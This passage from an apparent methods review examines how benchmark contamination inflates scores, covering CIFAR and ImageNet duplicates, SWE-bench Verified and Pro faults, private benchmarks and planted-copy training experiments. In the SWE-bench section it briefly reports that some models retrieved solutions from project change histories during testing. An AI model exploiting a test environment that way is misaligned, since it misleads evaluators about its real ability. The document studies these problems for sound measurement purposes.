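| BLEU-4 | MindVLM | 10.9 | 12.5 | −1.6 (−3.6 to +0.6) |

Training on a photograph should not normally make a model worse at describing it, so the seen photographs were probably harder. Yin and colleagues give a plausible reason, which is that LLaVA's developers chose richly annotated scenes with many objects. Such scenes are harder to caption, and the brain study's cropping was more likely to cut objects out of them. Yin and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence that memorised material raised the scores, and they decline to interpret the size or direction of the gap. Some of the "unseen" photographs may also have been used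 to train LLaVA's vision encoder, which comes from CLIP, whose training data are not public.

### When the seen images are harder or easier

The main objection to the method is that the gap between seen and unseen images has two parts:

E − U = (E − E0) + (E0 − U)

The first part, E − E0, is what exposure added to the accuracy on the seen images. The second, E0 − U, is the gap that would have existed without exposure, because one group of images is harder than the other. The comparison estimates only the sum of the two, and a larger test set makes that estimate more precise but does not separate the parts.

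LLaVA's CIDEr gap of −14.9 could mean that the seen photographs were 14.9 points harder and exposure added nothing. It fits equally well if they were 20 points harder and exposure added 5, in which case leakage would have raised the score on the whole test set by about 1.2 points. Yin and colleagues also argue that memorised captions would have shown up in BLEU-4, where neither model has a significant gap. But harder photographs lower BLEU-4 too, so they could also hide a gain from memory there.

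Overlap and Clean can differ greatly in difficulty. On Kinetics-700, a benchmark of human actions in video clips, CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on Overlap than on Clean. Radford and colleagues found that many of the matches were black frames from transitions between scenes, in which no model can recognise an action. On CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, many matches were false ones between small objects such as birds or planes, so Overlap may have contained a different mix of classes. The team suspects that other datasets have subtler differences and concedes that these could mask the effect of memorisation.

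A difference in difficulty can also look like leakage, and it may explain part of the 34-point gap between copied and uncopied sketches in the CLIP retraining study.

Radford and colleagues defend their method by noting that Kolesnikov and colleagues had tried both approaches on Google's JFT-300M and found little difference between them. This supports the method, but the benchmark labels had not leaked in that case, so there may have been little inflation for either approach to detect.

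### Using a model that never saw the data

A better reply to the objection is to estimate the difference in difficulty with a second model that trained on neither group of images. If this control model also does better on the "seen" images, exposure cannot be the reason. Write Cs for its accuracy on the images that the first model had seen, and Cu for its accuracy on the others. Subtracting the control's gap gives an estimate of the effect of exposure:

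estimated E − E0 = (E − U) − (Cs − Cu)

In the opening example, the exposed model got 95% of the seen images and 80% of the unseen ones right, a gap of 15 points. Suppose a control model gets 78% and 70% on the same two groups. Its gap is 8 points, so exposure accounts for the other 7 points of the exposed model's gap. Since a tenth of the test set was seen, exposure inflates the overall score by 0.7 points, which is the correct figure for that example.

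The estimate is correct only if Cs − Cu equals E0 − U, meaning that the control model's gap matches the one the exposed model would have had without the leak. This is a strong assumption. A less accurate control might get 60% of the seen images and 45% of the unseen ones right, and the auditor would conclude from this 15-point gap that exposure had no effect. A very accurate control might get nearly everything right in both groups, and the auditor would then attribute nearly all of the exposed model's 15-point gap to exposure. Which images are hard can also depend on a model's design or training data. The two unexposed models that Vangala and colleagues tried on the brain-tumour scans would give estimates 13.6 points apart if used as controls.

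Using several control models at least shows how much the result depends on which control is chosen. The auditor must also know that the controls never trained on the test images, which is difficult when developers keep their training data secret. Yin and colleagues also tested MindVLM with two other models, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3, but did not check whether either had trained on the test photographs, so neither can serve as a control without further work.

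The best control would be a model with the same design and training as the exposed model, but without the leaked images. A team would have to train that model, and it would be the same cleaned model that a retraining experiment produces. Other controls are cheaper but bring back some doubt about the difficulty of the images. That doubt matters little when p is 0.06%, as it was for Woo and colleagues, and much more when p is 23%, as it was for MindVLM.

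### Disclosure without a measurement

A developer that cannot or does not measure the effect of a leak can still disclose the leak. The coding-tool company Cursor did this in July 2026, when it released the model Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor reported that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data. It wrote that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, its coding benchmark, and that "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, removed the data for future models, and was preparing a larger update to the benchmark.

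This is the weakest of the responses that keep the model, because it gives the direction of the error but doesn't estimate its size. It is still useful, because outsiders could hardly have discovered the leak themselves, and they now know not to compare Grok 4.5 with other models on this benchmark. They cannot correct the score, since Cursor published neither the share of affected tasks nor separate results for them. Even Cursor might have had trouble comparing seen with unseen tasks, because the leaked material was a body of code, not a list of test questions. If most of the tasks draw on that code, there may be no unseen subset.

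Readers can also see a score without its warning. Cursor left the CursorBench result out of its announcement, but its product page for Grok 4.5 lists the benchmark among the model's results. Cursor reports that a later model, Grok 4.7, scored 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1, presumably the updated version.

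## The case for replacing the test set

Researchers can also test models on new images instead of cleaning the training data. This requires no retraining and no list of training images, so it works for proprietary models too. A clean test set gives a fair score for every model tested on it, whereas retraining on cleaned data gives one only for the retrained model.

New test images also address a kind of leakage that no search for copies can find. Researchers who try many settings and keep whichever scores best on the test set are fitting the model to that test set, even if none of its images are in the training data. Deleting training images does not undo this fitting, but the fitting gives the model no special advantage on new test images.

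The replacement items must be new to the model, not just to the benchmark. The safest are unpublished items or items created after the developer collected the training data.

### Replacing only the duplicates in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures from web search engines. Barz and Denzler trained a small network on each training set and used its embeddings to find the closest training image to each test image.

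One annotator then went through the pairs, closest first, and sorted them into four categories. In an "exact duplicate", almost all the pixels match. A "near-duplicate" is an altered copy of the same camera shot. "Very similar" images come from different shots, but the difference is noticeable only at second glance. The annotator labeled all other pairs "different" and stopped after 20 of these in a row, so the search could have missed duplicates further down the list.

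Barz and Denzler report that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set. Their detailed counts show that these percentages include some duplicates between two test images. Counting only matches with the training set gives 286 images (2.9%) in CIFAR-10 and 891 (8.9%) in CIFAR-100, most of them near-duplicates. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because it is harder to find 500 different pictures of maple trees than 5,000 different pictures of birds.

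Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates in the test sets with other pictures from Tiny Images and called the results ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. They compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data and rejected it if it duplicated any of them. They left the training sets unchanged so that people could still use networks they had already trained. They could not find trained networks for the architectures they wanted to compare, so they trained six themselves. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network got wrong.

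| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped places, but they had been only 0.01 points apart, a difference of one image in 10,000.

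In the abstract of their 2020 journal version, Barz and Denzler describe a drop in accuracy of 9% to 14% "relative to the original performance". This is easy to misread, because figures of that size fit the relative rise in errors rather than the fall in accuracy. ResNeXt, for example, made 11% more errors on ciFAIR-10 than on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 96.1%.

Leakage explains only part of the rise in errors. The change in score equals the inflation only if the new images are as hard as the old ones would have been for a model that had not seen them in training, and the published figures suggest that they were harder. ResNet-110 got all 286 leaked CIFAR-10 images right. After 325 images were replaced, it made 51 more errors, so it must have got at least 16% of the new images wrong, compared with about 5% of the images that stayed. On CIFAR-100, the same calculation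 gives an error rate of at least 35% on the new images and at most 29% on the others.

Suppose the leaked images would have been about as hard as the rest of the test set if the model had not been exposed to them. Then leakage raised ResNet-110's score by about 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, while switching to the replacement test sets lowered it by 0.51 and 3.19 points. Most of the small drop on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from harder replacement images, but leakage still explains most of the drop on CIFAR-100.

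### ImageNet-V2 and the problem of difficulty

The problem is greater when researchers replace the whole test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to find out whether a decade of tuning on the same images had made the scores misleading. Their ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images.

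Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure closely. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals and showed them in grids to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers picked out the pictures that showed a given class, such as "goldfish". The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the class. The researchers then chose, for each class, new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

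All the models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

To explain this, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write A for a model's accuracy on the old test set and A\* for the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of images collected in the same way. Write B and B\* for the same two quantities with the new test set. Then

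A − B = (A − A\*) + (A\* − B\*) + (B\* − B)

The first part, A − A\*, comes mostly from fitting models to the particular images in the old test set. The middle part is the difference in difficulty between images collected in the two ways. The last part comes from chance in selecting the new images, and with 10,000 images it is unlikely to exceed about 1 point.

One model cannot show how much of the drop comes from fitting and how much from difficulty, so the team compared many models from about ten years of research. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If this tuning caused the drop, progress on the old images should have carried over only partly to the new ones. In fact, it carried over more than fully. On ImageNet, the results lie close to the line

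new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

where both accuracies are in percent. A model with 60% on the old images gets about 46.4% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%. A 20-point gain on the old set therefore comes with a 22-point gain on the new one. The ranking of the models also barely changed.

The team then tested the other explanation by drawing two more test sets from the same candidate photographs. One contained the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet test set. The other was a random choice among images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original. On the matched set, accuracy was 11.8 points lower. Average accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points across the three sets, although all of them contained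 correctly labelled photographs from Flickr.

Recht and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from slightly harder images. They concede that their test would miss overfitting that raised every model's old score by the same amount. Copies in the training data cannot have contributed much. Kolesnikov and colleagues found near duplicates in that data for 879 test images, and these could add at most 1.8 points.

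The new images were harder even though the team had matched their selection frequencies to those of the original images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that one reason was noise in the selection frequencies, because often only about ten workers had judged each image. Suppose eight out of ten workers pick a photograph straight from Flickr, and eight out of ten also pick an original ImageNet photograph. Many Flickr search results are poor examples of their class, so the Flickr photograph probably got a few lucky votes. The ImageNet photograph had already passed an earlier selection, so its eight votes are less likely to be luck. Matching on the votes therefore pairs good images with slightly worse ones.

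In the first measurement, the average selection frequency was 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. With 40 new judgements per image, it was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop.

Labels may also explain some of the drop, because many photographs show several things but the benchmark accepts only one answer. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) rescored 315 networks by comparing each photograph's valid labels with the same number of the network's top guesses. This greatly reduced the gap between the two test sets. Workers may also be less likely to pick a photograph that shows several things, so this correction may overlap with Engstrom's and can't simply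 be added to it.

Replacement test sets for newer benchmarks can also be harder than the originals, sometimes on purpose. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of the company's programming benchmark with larger tasks and stricter grading. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while Gemini 4 Argon went from 47.5% to 26.3%. Harder tasks do not affect all models equally, so Gemini's larger drop does not show that leakage had helped it more than twice as much.

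### SWE-bench Verified and the benchmark that replaced it

Developers of language models have had to replace a leading benchmark more than once. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives a model a real problem report and the code from before the fix. The model passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot access. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers checked the tasks, and it became a standard measure of progress.

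OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leakage and faulty tests as the reasons.

To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. For the strongest cases, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material, but it does not measure how much that raised their scores.

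Engineers checked the tests for 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required details that the problem report did not mention, such as a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix failed if it used another name. Others checked for features missing from the report. These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

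Leakage matters more when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model can hardly guess it, but may produce it if it trained on the project's code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, it recalled that version 4.1 of Django, a web programming toolkit, had added a parameter the tests required. If leaked knowledge explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to the score. The actual effect could be smaller, because some successes may have been good guesses, or larger, because leakage could also have helped with ordinary tasks.

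OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The same kind of questioning had turned up fewer and milder signs of leakage with this benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, as it announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

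In July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation was made, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it because about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, had found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers had found 249. The best score had also risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score between 66% and 73%, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones. It could have done so because some tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes, or because it guessed or remembered unstated requirements.

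The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. Some models had found the solutions in the projects' records of past changes while taking the test. New tasks do not prevent this kind of cheating if the test environment contains the answers.

OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, instead of tasks adapted from public projects. It did not name a successor this time.

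### Private and refreshed test sets

In its February post, OpenAI argued for tests that experts write privately, since developers cannot accidentally train on unpublished questions. Other benchmarks add new questions at regular intervals, so some are always newer than a model's training data.

Whether these measures make a benchmark last longer is less clear. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks to find out which ones had become saturated, meaning that the scores of the best models were too close to tell apart. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided it by the estimated uncertainty in that gap, and called the result R. Their saturation index is

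index = exp(−R²)

which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, and the team advises against relying on secrecy alone.

But the sample included only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated. If privacy halved that rate, we would expect one saturated private benchmark instead of two, a difference too small for a study this size to detect.

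Two benchmarks that regularly add new questions, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, also scored high on the index, at 0.99 and 0.77. These scores depend on how the team estimated uncertainty. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they used the square root of the number of questions, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. With all 1,000 counted, the same formula gives about 0.70 for LiveBench and almost zero for LiveCodeBench, where the top five models were 3.9 points apart. The evidence that LiveCodeBench is saturated is therefore weak.

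People who favour private tests can also reply that saturation and leakage are different problems. A test with no leakage will saturate once the best models have mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation can be a sign of success. A badly leaked test may still produce well-separated scores if some models have memorised more of it than others. The index measures only how close the top scores are, so it cannot show whether keeping a test private prevents inflated scores, which is the main reason for doing so.

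Another drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the questions. OpenAI's engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro by reading the tasks, the tests and the original fixes, which only the owner can do with a private benchmark.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of its audits and leakage checks, the unstated requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The owner of a private benchmark could publish most of this without revealing the questions, but readers would have to trust the owner's audit.

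## How much does overlap raise a score?

On image benchmarks, the measured effect of overlap ranges from slightly negative to almost 20 points. The table lists cases from smallest to largest effect. The difference is the reported score minus either the score on the unseen items (subset comparison) or the retrained model's score (retraining).

| Benchmark and model | Test items with a match in training | Difference in points | Method |
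|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.4% | −0.6 | Subset comparison |
| BhopalMLS laser scans, 36 evaluations | 63% of scenes | Close to 0 | Subset comparison |
| ImageNet, network pretrained on JFT-300M | 13% | 0.3 | Retraining |
| ImageNet, OpenCLIP | 4.6% | 0.6 | Subset comparison |
| ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP | 3.1%, plus many related images | 5.4 | Retraining |
| MalNet-Tiny malware images | 36% | 8.4 | Retraining with a new split |
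| AICrowd satellite images, HiSup | 93% | 14.0 | Subset comparison |
| Waste photographs, two small networks | 90% of objects | 15 to 19 | Retraining with a new split |

### Small overlaps in well-known datasets

Ramos and colleagues searched 20 splits of seven image datasets for leaked images. In ImageNet's own training set, they found exact copies of 1.54% of the test images and near copies of another 1.95%. The lowest rate within a dataset was 0.69%, for TextCaps, a captioning benchmark. Overlap with LAION-400M, the web collection, was often higher, ranging from 1.8% of Flickr30k (a set of captioned photographs) to 10.7% of the OpenImages test images. The true rates are probably higher, because the search missed most altered copies.

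The team then measured the effect on three tasks by comparing subsets. In the first, OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, classified ImageNet's validation images without training on ImageNet's labels. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 images with a near-identical match in LAION and 53.5% of the rest. The gap is 14 points, but so few images leaked that it raises overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

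Even the 14 points are probably not all due to exposure. OpenCLIP scored only 60.2% on the 271 validation images with an exact copy in LAION. Training on the same picture should help at least as much as training on a similar one, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the lower score. Many of the near matches may have been easy pictures, such as standard product photographs.

The second task was ordinary classification by networks trained on ImageNet, where the labels had leaked along with the images. Of the 1,680 validation images with an exact or near match in the training set, 812 had the same label as their match and 868 had a different one. ResNet-50 correctly classified 96% of the images with the same label, 31% of those with a different label, and 81% of the images without a match. The same-label images therefore raised its total score by about 0.2 points, and the different-label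 images lowered it by 0.9.

For the third task, OpenCLIP had to pick the right caption out of 31,783 for a Flickr30k photograph. Its first choice was right for 45.6% of the photographs with an exact copy in LAION and 36.0% of those without one. For near copies, the gap was 1.9 points, well within the variation between repeats. Because 1.8% of the photographs leaked, even a 10-point gap adds less than 0.2 points to the whole benchmark's score.

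Ramos and colleagues also noticed that scores on leaked photographs varied less from one repeat to the next, and suggest that this is because the model had trained on them. A simpler explanation is that the repeats must have shared many of the same photographs, because each used 200 and fewer than 600 had leaked in total.

### A benchmark that leaked almost completely

In the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, networks trace the outlines of buildings in satellite images. Adimoolam and colleagues found 56,608 of the challenge's 60,697 test images in the training set. In a supplement to the 2026 version of their paper, they compared the scores of HiSup, a leading network for this task, on seen and unseen test images, using weights already trained on AICrowd.

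The score is average precision (AP), which is high when a network finds most of the buildings and marks few that don't exist. AP50 counts a building as found if the traced outline overlaps the true one by at least half, AP75 requires three quarters, and plain AP averages over several overlap thresholds.

| Test images | AP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.4 | 92.7 | 85.3 |
| Seen | 79.7 | 92.7 | 85.4 |
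| Unseen | 65.4 | 87.1 | 74.5 |

HiSup's AP is 14.3 points higher on seen images than on unseen ones, almost the same as OpenCLIP's gap on ImageNet. But leakage may account for 14 points of HiSup's total score and at most 0.6 of OpenCLIP's, because 93% of HiSup's test set had leaked, compared with less than 5% of OpenCLIP's.

Unseen images could also be harder, as in any subset comparison. But some of the images have wrong or incomplete annotations, and HiSup and another network, PolyWorld, reproduced the same mistakes, which is separate evidence of memorisation. A network that had only learned what buildings look like would be unlikely to leave out the same building that an annotator forgot.

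The gap could even be smaller than the true effect of overlap. The seen group contains only exact duplicates, but about 97% of the test images have a match if rotated and mirrored copies also count. More than half of the 4,089 "unseen" images may therefore have had a rotated or mirrored copy in the training set, which would have raised HiSup's score on them too.

Retraining on clean data would take little compute, but the resulting score would be hard to interpret. Only 29,338 of the 280,741 training images remain after removing duplicates, and 15,392 after also removing those that occur in the validation set. A network trained on these would have about half as many distinct images to learn from, which would also lower its score, so a size-matched control would be essential.

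### Wrong labels and overlap in the same dataset

RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. It has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and resume, all from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. In *Revising RVL-CDIP* (June 2026), Larson, Nagy and colleagues reported both label errors and overlap between the benchmark's test and training sets. Two of them, Larson and Leach, published a fuller audit that October, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*.

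The audit measured label errors and overlap separately. Seven students spent about two years checking every page and found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the 16 categories, and most of the others belong in a different one. To find overlap, an automatic search compared the layout and text of the pages, and it matched 35.2% of the test pages to pages in the training set. Some matches are second scans of the same page, while others are different documents on the same printed form, such as two purchase orders.

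Across all 16 categories, the rate of wrong labels is almost uncorrelated with the rate of overlap. For example, letters have the most wrong labels (31%) but little overlap (12%), while 82% of specifications have a match and only 3% are mislabeled.

Larson and Leach also retrained 13 models after fixing all the defects they had found, and accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The fixes included correcting labels, which should raise accuracy, and removing copies, which should lower it, so the rise does not show how much leakage had affected the scores. If a model would get 90% of the matched pages right without any exposure, overlap can add at most 3.5 points to its total score.

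Wrong labels can also increase the gain from leakage. One placeholder page, which only states that the image is not available online, appears hundreds of times in the dataset, usually with the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 copies in the test set. This counted as correct for 43 of them, although the page is not an advertisement. Unlike the conflicting labels on ImageNet's copies, these wrong labels mostly agreed with one another, so the classifiers gained points by learning them.

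### A null result from laser scans

Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2027), in *BhopalMLS*, tested for overlap in location rather than duplicate images. They scanned about 10 km of streets in Bhopal, India, with a handheld laser, and networks had to label each point by category, such as building, road or vehicle. They split the data by walking path, using paths 1 to 4 for training and paths 7 and 8 for testing. No scan is in both sets, but the paths run close together, and about half of the area in the test scans also appears in the training scans.

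Chauhan and colleagues split the test data into 180 scenes that do not overlap with any training scene and 306 that do, then rescored 36 evaluations of various networks on both groups. They used mean intersection-over-union, which divides the number of correctly labelled points in each category by the number that either the network or the annotators assigned to that category, then averages over the categories. Scores on the scenes without overlap were 0.33 points higher with 12 categories and 0.08 points lower with 21. They conclude that overlap did not inflate the benchmark.

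They caution that the two groups come from different streets. Path 7 supplied 162 of the 180 scenes without overlap, while path 8 supplied 186 of the 306 with it. Path 8 has more buildings and hardly any trees. But they argue that a difference between the paths could cancel a real leakage effect only if it were equal and opposite.

The averages also combine two opposite results, which weakens the null result. With 21 categories, the team had trained the whole network on the Bhopal data in ten evaluations, and these scored an average of 1.7 points lower on the scenes without overlap. In eight others, it had trained only a final layer on top of a fixed network (a "linear probe"), and these scored 1.7 points higher. A linear probe has far fewer weights to adjust, so it can memorise much less and can serve as a rough control for difficulty. By that standard, the scenes with overlap were harder,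 and exposure may have raised the fully trained networks' scores on them by about 3 points. With 12 categories, the same comparison gives about 2 points, from only eight evaluations.

This is not strong evidence of leakage either, because linear probes are less accurate and different scenes may be hard for them. A better test would compare path 7's 162 scenes without overlap to its 120 scenes with overlap. That would need no retraining.

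### How many copies it takes

These audits all measured accidental leaks. To find out how the effect grows with the number of copies, researchers have to plant test items in the training data. The most careful experiments of this kind use language models.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, 2026) used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with 5,000 test questions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (adjustable weights), on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set, including the solutions. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. They trained every model from scratch, including one of each size without the test set for comparison.

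Models trained with up to 10 copies of the test data scored about as badly as models trained without any, which could solve almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly 100%.

The models had still learned something from the smaller doses. The team also measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the reference solution, and this fell with just one copy. To judge how much one copy was worth, they fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with different amounts of computation C:

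loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

E here is the loss that would remain however long the model trained (unrelated to the E used for accuracy on seen items). On clean data, E was about 3.6. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below that, so by this estimate no amount of clean training could have matched them. The exact figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from five small models and the team trained each combination only once. Still, the result shows that a leak can leave a clear trace in a model without changing its score.

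All of the improvement came from memorising the text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost zero, even for models trained on 316 copies of the originals.

A hundred copies is an extreme case. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's. A few copies of a test image may still do harm, because image networks usually go through their training data many times. CLIP made 32 passes, so it trained 32 times on an image that had leaked once.

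A label is also much easier to memorise than a worked solution. To solve a MATH problem from memory, a model may have to reproduce hundreds of tokens without a serious error, and the team found that scores fell as solutions got longer. Scores also fell when they raised the temperature, which makes the model choose its words more randomly. Among models trained on 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1, a common setting, cut the score by a factor of up to 40. An image classifier avoids both problems because it outputs only its most likely label.

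### What later training does

More training on other text can weaken the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text without adding copies of the test set. This lowered the loss on the test problems for clean models. It raised the loss for heavily exposed models, because the copies became a smaller share of their training text. Extra training began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter models and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter models.

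They describe this as consistent with an earlier experiment by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues (2025), who trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and tested them on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. To save computation, Bordt's team inserted different test questions different numbers of times within a single training run. Score inflation grew predictably with model size and the number of copies, but long enough training on new text could cancel it.

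However, a model may still remember test items even when its score no longer shows it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training two versions of each of four existing models, which had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version, they added five copies each of the GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks) test sets to the first 2 billion tokens. That version's score rose sharply at first, but after the remaining 23 billion tokens it was about the same as the clean version's.

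Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both twins further on each benchmark's official training questions, which contained no test items. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts each question several times and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. After either method, the exposed twin was ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4.

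The researchers also tested the models on GSMPlus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks. After fine-tuning, the exposed twin had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks, so its gain was entirely inflation. After reinforcement learning, it also had a smaller advantage on the new tasks. Some of that gain was real improvement, perhaps because the planted questions were good training material or used the same wording as the tests.

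These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 60% accuracy the researchers' method gives a margin of about 3.7 points either way for the difference between two models, not counting variation between training runs. A single gap of 2 points proves little, but a gap in almost every model is better evidence. The gap could also understate the effect of overlap if the companies that built the original models had already trained them on these test questions, because both twins would then have been exposed from the start.

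When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, the loss on the test problems rose for every model that had trained on many more than 10 copies. This looks like the opposite result, but they compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared exposed models with clean ones. Schaeffer's heavily exposed models had memorized the test problems almost perfectly, and fine-tuning overwrote some of that memory while improving their ability to solve new problems. With fewer than 10 copies, fine-tuning lowered the loss, which is compatible with Kocyigit and Yildirim's result for five copies.

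### What governs the size

The share of leaked items and the room left for improvement limit how much leakage can inflate a score. Schaeffer's models could solve almost nothing without the leak, so their scores had room to rise by almost the whole scale. Room for improvement may also explain why, in an earlier machine translation experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, leakage inflated scores most for languages with little training text.

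How much a model gains from overlap depends partly on whether the answers leaked too. Google's retraining experiment with JFT-300M, where the images had leaked without their benchmark labels, implies a gain of about 2 points per hundred matched images. For ResNet-50, the gap on matched images with the correct label was 15 points, though this comes from comparing subsets and may partly reflect easier images. Language models show the same difference. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Minhao Jiang and colleagues (2024), who added either the test questions alone or the questions with their answers to the training data, and found substantial gains when the answers were included.

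How much overlap raises a score depends on how often the model trains on the test item and how much other material it trains on. The number of copies and the number of passes through the data together determine how often it trains on the item.

Model size can increase or reduce the gain from overlap. In Schaeffer's experiment, larger language models gained more from the same number of copies, even though the copies were a smaller share of their training text. But a larger model may also have less to gain from a leak. ResNet-152, a larger and more accurate version of ResNet-50, had a gap of 12 points on ImageNet's correctly labelled matches, compared with 15 for ResNet-50. Both networks got about 96% of those images right, but ResNet-152 did better on the unseen ones.

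Later training can reduce score inflation or bring it back, so an audit should test the finished model. Kocyigit and Yildirim would have found almost no effect if they had stopped before fine-tuning.

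## Does overlap change which method comes first?

People often care more about a benchmark's ranking than its scores. Someone choosing a model wants to know which is best, and someone proposing a new method usually has to show that it beats the old ones. If leakage raised every score by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct.

Suppose method A would score 80% without any leakage and method B would score 76%. Half of the test images are in the training data (p = 50%). If exposure makes each method 10 points more accurate on those images, both total scores rise by 5 points, to 85% and 81%, and A still leads by 4. But suppose B memorises more, so that exposure adds 16 points to its accuracy on the seen images and only 4 to A's. The totals are then 82% for A and 84% for B, and the worse method comes first. In general,

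reported lead = true lead + difference in inflation

Here B's true lead over A is −4 points and its extra inflation is 6 points, which gives B a reported lead of 2.

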